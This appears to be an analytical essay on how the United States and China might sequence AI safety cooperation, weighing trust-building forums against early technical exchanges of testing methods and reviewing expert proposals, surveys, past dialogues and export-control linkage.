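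Small projects therefore need less trust only if they reduce the possible loss by a larger proportion than the benefit of cooperating. Halving both leaves the trust required unchanged. Testing one secret model instead of ten may not help much if a rival could learn the most valuable technique from the first. Testing a model that anyone can download helps more, because it removes most of the possible loss while both sides still learn whether their methods agree.

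The model also leaves out the possibility that a trustworthy partner may refuse to cooperate because it is afraid to trust the other side. If Beijing thought there was an 80% chance that Washington was trustworthy, but only a 70% chance that a trustworthy Washington would trust Beijing enough to go ahead, Beijing should expect only a 56% chance of cooperation.

In other cases trust isn't the obstacle. Trump said in September that he would rather not integrate with China on AI because the United States was ahead. If he meant it, he would rather both countries refuse to cooperate than have both cooperate honestly, at least on access to models. Beijing could not change that preference by proving its honesty, so a trust-building forum would address the wrong problem.

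### What builds trust

A government learns most about its rival from actions that an untrustworthy government would be unlikely to take. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 50% chance that Washington is trustworthy, and Washington then takes a step that a trustworthy government would take 90% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30% of the time. Beijing's estimate should rise to 75%, and a second such step should raise it to 90%, which is enough for the riskier project above.

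Attending a meeting is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness. If a trustworthy government would attend 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 90%, attendance at one meeting should raise the estimated chance that a government is trustworthy only from 50% to 51%. It would take 34 such meetings to reach the higher threshold. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the usual objection to talks, which is that attending requires so little sacrifice that it reveals little about a government's trustworthiness.

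Small technical steps have a similar weakness. A government that planned to cheat later might behave well in a minor exchange to get a better offer from its rival. The safest first steps therefore tend to reveal the least about a government's intentions. Disclosing an embarrassing AI incident that the rival had not noticed would be more convincing than sending a delegation, because the rival could use the admission against the government that made it.

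In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way for rivals to begin cooperating with little trust, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a series of small conciliatory steps. It describes each one in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites a response, but doesn't require a promise from the other side first. It continues for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, and takes larger steps only if the rival reciprocates. No step may leave the government unable to defend itself, and if the rival takes advantage, the government responds firmly but to a limited extent.

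Washington could announce that it will publish, on a fixed date, how it tests whether a model can break into a simulated hospital network. If Beijing published a comparable procedure, Washington could follow with results for an American open-weight model. Neither step would require a forum. But critics at home would probably call an unanswered step a concession. Beijing might also conclude that Washington would have published the procedure anyway to help American companies, and so learn little about American intentions.

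The same process can also erode trust. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, amid claims that Chinese firms had copied American ones. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Each side could describe its measures as defensive, but they gave the other side reason to expect more such measures.

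Meetings can also quickly settle questions such as who is on duty or what each side means by an incident, since officials have little reason to lie about these. An official meeting also gives people permission to take part. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at an event in October that official talks mattered because they gave Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that permission, an engineer at a state-linked Chinese institute might take a serious personal risk by comparing methods with Americans. This is a good reason to hold an official meeting before technical work, but a single meeting could be enough.

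### The orders that experts propose

Few published proposals ask for general trust before any technical exchange. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, by Hass and Chan, lists three measures that Chan says do not require "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the centre, put more weight on politics. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) recommends different sequences for military and civilian subjects.

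The table also includes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

| Proposal | What comes first | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular technical exchange on a short list of risks | Red lines and limits on releasing models, after confidence-building |
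| Sheehan | Working-level talks on testing, with each side acting on its own | A structured, continuing dialogue |
| Kimmel | A working group that shares low-cost information | Closer technical and political cooperation |
| Triolo | A crisis mechanism with agreed red lines | Not specified |
| McGuire | Narrow talks on AI safety | Agreements that constrain both countries |
| Chan | Non-binding guidelines, limited information sharing and a hotline | More sharing, added piece by piece |
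| Xiao | Emergency contact points | A fuller system of crisis communication |
| Sun, military subjects | Wider support for existing principles | Detailed risk assessments and red lines |
| Sun, civilian subjects | Cooperation on assessing shared risks | Work on jobs, development and public health |

The Americans disagree most about whether the talks should be a negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander think they should not. They want specialists from government agencies to meet often and tell each other how they identify and reduce particular risks, without either side waiting for a concession. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Sheehan. In their view, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons worked the same way, since each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control. The two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but neither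 made its policy conditional on the other's.

This arrangement is easy to start because there is no bargain for either side to break. But if both governments only do what already suits them, they learn little about whether they can trust each other when cooperation requires sacrifices. MacCarthy and Schonander expect the exchanges to restore a minimum of trust before anyone discusses red lines, but it isn't obvious that unconditional steps would do so.

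McGuire would go further, with agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such agreements would give the talks a purpose that an exchange of methods lacks, but they would also bring back the problems of checking compliance and enforcing the limits. He seems to regard them as distant. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations can currently support, though dialogue could still build confidence.

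Triolo's red lines would cover AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase, but some of these subjects may be easier to agree on than others. The two governments might agree early on a red line against helping terrorists make a pathogen, because neither would have to give up much. A red line on hacking would be harder to agree on, because it would restrict both countries' intelligence agencies and raise the old question of who judges a violation.

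Sheehan's case for beginning with testing depends less on trust than the others. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he says that Chinese developers test for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American ones. He thinks this is partly because they already have to meet many government requirements and so add few voluntary tests. If a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans, the United States benefits from better Chinese testing even if it gets nothing in return. In terms of the model, the United States therefore loses less if it is exploited. The argument works only for testing methods that don't also help developers build the dangerous ability.

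His colleague Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would also start with testing but is more positive about what China already does. He cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described their results as similar to his own company's. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organize red teams, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or what specialist biology they feed into them. He wants the American government to consult AI developers about where to draw these lines, but to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

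James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, would start with standards, principles and guidelines, which he thought were more realistic than arms control. China Daily reports that he rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. But technical exchanges might supply some of that data, so his reasons do not clearly favour starting with principles.

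Chan's non-binding guidelines would include shared definitions of high-risk uses and basic restrictions on help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. He wants to prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose whichever country's models have weaker restrictions. Shared restrictions make sense for models that companies run on their own servers, but a guideline can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and removing the restrictions. He also proposes sharing examples of how people have tried to misuse models. At the October event he suggested starting with "selective sharing", which could include discussing incidents that are already public.

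In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose combining a forum with technical work in a standing dialogue modelled on the military maritime talks. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials and industry representatives, who would work on shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and reviews after incidents. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. On this view, the technical work gives officials a reason to keep attending.

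Of the Chinese proposals, Xiao's comes closest to saying that trust must come first, but it also calls for concrete steps. This differs from the common assumption among outsiders that Beijing wants principles and atmosphere while Washington wants substance. Xiao writes that the main obstacles are political rather than technical, and that official progress probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She doesn't recommend a long series of meetings to build that confidence. She asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and proposes practical measures such as contact points and a joint technical working group. She also acknowledges that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which has left Americans to set much of it.

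Sun's division by subject is consistent with Kydd's model. On military AI, he would promote existing principles among other nuclear powers and at the United Nations rather than rush into technical cooperation, because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness. He would also use Track II talks to explore whether the nuclear principle could extend to other strategic weapons. In civilian areas, he sees room to start work on how to assess risks.

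In a commentary quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. A technical exchange could therefore fail for political reasons even if it exposed no secrets. This risk might be lower if each side presented its own method before anyone drafted a common one.

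These scholars do not speak for the government. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That is broader than anything the Tsinghua scholars suggest as a first step, and Washington has said it opposes global rules. The narrower Chinese proposals are probably a better starting point, but it is unclear how much official support they have.

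### What former negotiators think is feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups rated 12 possible subjects for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and value (how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

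Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials put only two subjects above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

Four subjects ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He would start with the first three because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align on them.

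This is very little evidence. Kimmel recruited the officials from his professional contacts and the other group from his contacts and their referrals, so neither sample is representative. If one former official changed a rating from 2 to 4, the average of the seven would rise by almost 0.3 points. No Chinese officials took part, although progress would depend on them just as much. The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret. Former negotiators may have learned from experience how often talks fail, or they may be applying lessons from trade and human rights to a subject that works differently. People who volunteer for Track II talks are presumably more hopeful than average.

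The poll didn't ask whether trust-building should come before technical work. But the former officials rated repairing software together as one of the two most feasible subjects, although Kimmel notes that it would require close cooperation. They apparently didn't think technical work had to wait for a long period of trust-building. A shared interest in safer software may have mattered more to them.

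### What the forums have produced

The best-known failure is the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. According to Singer, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander instead recall that the agenda was military uses of AI.

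Signs of the mismatch had appeared months earlier. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published before the Geneva meeting, compared the two governments' accounts of their agreement to hold talks. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety, while Xinhua said only that the two countries would establish a dialogue on AI. The commentary warned that without common objectives the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances", and that trying to settle export controls there would be a nonstarter.

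Geneva is a poor test of whether forums build trust, because the delegations had come to discuss different things. The newsletter that quotes Cai says the meeting led to the nuclear statement six months later. That is possible, but other officials were discussing AI at the same time. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing first gave the idea of AI talks a "cold shoulder", but that Biden and Xi later discussed the subject, as did Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang. Any of those conversations could have produced the statement.

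Yaqi Li argues in the essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that research cooperation can go ahead without official sponsorship. Private foundations can pay for it and universities can host it, so it doesn't depend on relations between presidents. Li contrasts this with US–China cooperation on climate change, which shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew its support.

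The main example is a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua that began in October 2019. It has had twelve rounds and continued through the pandemic, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. In August 2024 the participants published a glossary that lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. The glossary doesn't require either government to adopt the other's definitions, but it is useful for talks that may depend on what words such as "incident" or "control" mean.

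The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West for five sessions since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems, including autonomous replication and helping to develop weapons. A later session in Shanghai addressed AI systems that deceive people. The scientists' statements of principle name specific behaviours, unlike most government statements, but they are not binding.

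Neither forum has clearly changed official policy. Li concedes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work. Researchers who attend Track II talks and analysts who brief Congress on competition with China mostly work in separate circles. Participating Chinese institutions are often closer to their government than their American counterparts are to theirs, which gives them more influence but makes their American partners wonder whether they are hearing independent views.

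A few developments might reflect the influence of outside experts. The Brookings commentary suggested, as an early win, an agreement that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions, and Biden and Xi endorsed a very similar principle later that year. But American policy had required human involvement since 2022. Sheehan observed that an AI safety framework backed by the Chinese government gave more attention to misuse and loss of control in 2025 than in 2024. Scientists in the dialogues had been warning about both risks, but so had AI companies and many published studies.

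Official talks resumed in 2026 after the Trump administration changed its mind. Gewirtz attributes that change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which persuaded officials that AI already had dangerous hacking abilities. Unofficial contacts may have helped them act on that concern. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Americans outside government tested ideas and looked for common ground before the May summit. But the initial cause seems to have been a new danger, and there is no sign that trust had grown.

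Li and Xiao also disagree about how well unofficial contact is going. Li writes that research cooperation intensified after Trump returned to office. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly, and that people need to know that attending meetings won't make future travel or academic exchanges harder. Both could be right if a small group of well-known scientists is meeting more often while ordinary researchers are meeting less. In that case, anyone judging by the number of conferences would overestimate how many people could staff a joint technical project.

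Some technical work can proceed without either government. Academics can compare tests of open-weight models or write a shared definition, but they can't authorize a laboratory to reveal a security failure or require a ministry to answer a warning. Sullivan argues that nothing can replace official talks, even though they may be "quite modest at first". He is plainly right about incident notification, though Li has the better argument about early research on test methods.

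### Whether talks buy delay

Kimmel describes critics who think China gains from long negotiations because they postpone changes it doesn't want. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, since a dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit and makes them look responsible.

The charge that talks buy Beijing time holds only if they postpone something that would otherwise have happened. If Washington delayed chip restrictions to protect a meeting, for example, Beijing would gain time. Chinese developers seem to be using time well. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores in early October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are a crude measure, but a government that is catching up may expect better terms later.

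However, the talks did not prevent Washington from tightening its chip rules on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue, so he can hardly have thought the dialogue required him to hold back. Officials may still have delayed or softened earlier measures, since such decisions rarely become public.

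By contrast, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market American think tank R Street, supports talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. This is some reason to state in advance what a forum may discuss, but US–China talks so far have drifted towards inactivity much more than towards binding limits.

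Building trust first can also delay technical work. Trust-building meetings do little harm if they postpone only other meetings, but if they postpone a useful exchange of test methods, both countries remain exposed in the meantime. AI companies may release several new models while officials are still getting to know each other. A forum could limit the delay by having engineers begin a small task at its first session and report on it at the next.

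### When politics interrupts

Official forums are easy to suspend. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, as well as climate talks. Kimmel also lists the pullbacks that followed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Cancelling meetings let Beijing show its anger without taking a more dangerous step.

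The AI talks stopped after Geneva without any comparable crisis. Gewirtz recalls that senior members of the new American administration openly mocked the idea of AI safety, so the United States no longer wanted the talks. A forum can therefore fail because of an election as well as a crisis, and more trust between the participants would have done little to prevent that.

The risk of interruption counts against long preparation. Suppose there is a one in four chance each year that a crisis halts all official cooperation. A one-year technical project that starts now would finish 75% of the time. If officials first spent two years building trust, the project would finish about 42% of the time. If those two years made the project itself immune to crises, the figure would rise to 56%, because a crisis could still end the forum before the project began. Even then, the meetings would have to improve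 the project's chances in some other way by about a third to make up for the wait.

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that an interrupted project is worthless. In practice, engineers who had already exchanged a test procedure would keep it. This is a reason to prefer projects that produce something useful every few months over projects that produce results only at the end.

Moving the work into unofficial forums reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue may have survived many crises partly because cancelling it would have sent a weaker message than cancelling official talks. If a Track II group began handling sensitive test results, it would become a more attractive target for politicians in both countries.

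### Keeping chips out of the talks

Nearly all the American proposals would keep export controls separate from AI cooperation. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose such a deal. McGuire wants tighter controls and thinks China could still cooperate on safety. Kimmel would leave export controls to the existing economic talks.

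There is a reasonable case for linking chips to a safety exchange. If Beijing gains little from the exchange itself, an offer on chips might give it a reason to take part, just as trades can save other negotiations. But the two commitments would be very unequal in how easily each side could check or reverse them. Washington can't recall chips after a Chinese company has installed them, and it would struggle to confirm that a Chinese developer had kept a promise about its internal testing.

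Separating AI talks from trade disputes is also difficult because the two governments have made AI part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry expects follow-up work to continue there, according to Global Times. Bessent and He Lifeng can therefore discuss tariffs, chips and AI incidents on the same trip. This gives the AI talks powerful sponsors, but it also makes it easier for a trade dispute to spill over into them. A separate technical group that reported to both men could keep their support, while its engineers would have no authority to discuss chips.

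Xiao's request for restraint before meetings is a milder form of linkage, in which Washington would keep its controls but avoid announcing new ones just before a session. Osgood would have recognized this as a small conciliatory step, and Beijing could respond by publishing the agenda that Xiao says it lacks. But regular meetings would frequently prevent Washington from announcing new controls, which is the delay that critics fear. Restricting the pause to a short, fixed period before each meeting would limit that delay.

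In November the Trump administration gave Beijing no such period. Xi met Trump anyway, and Bessent described an understanding on military AI on his return. The new chip restrictions evidently did not prevent a statement of principle. It is unknown whether they affected the expert session that officials had reportedly planned for the following week.
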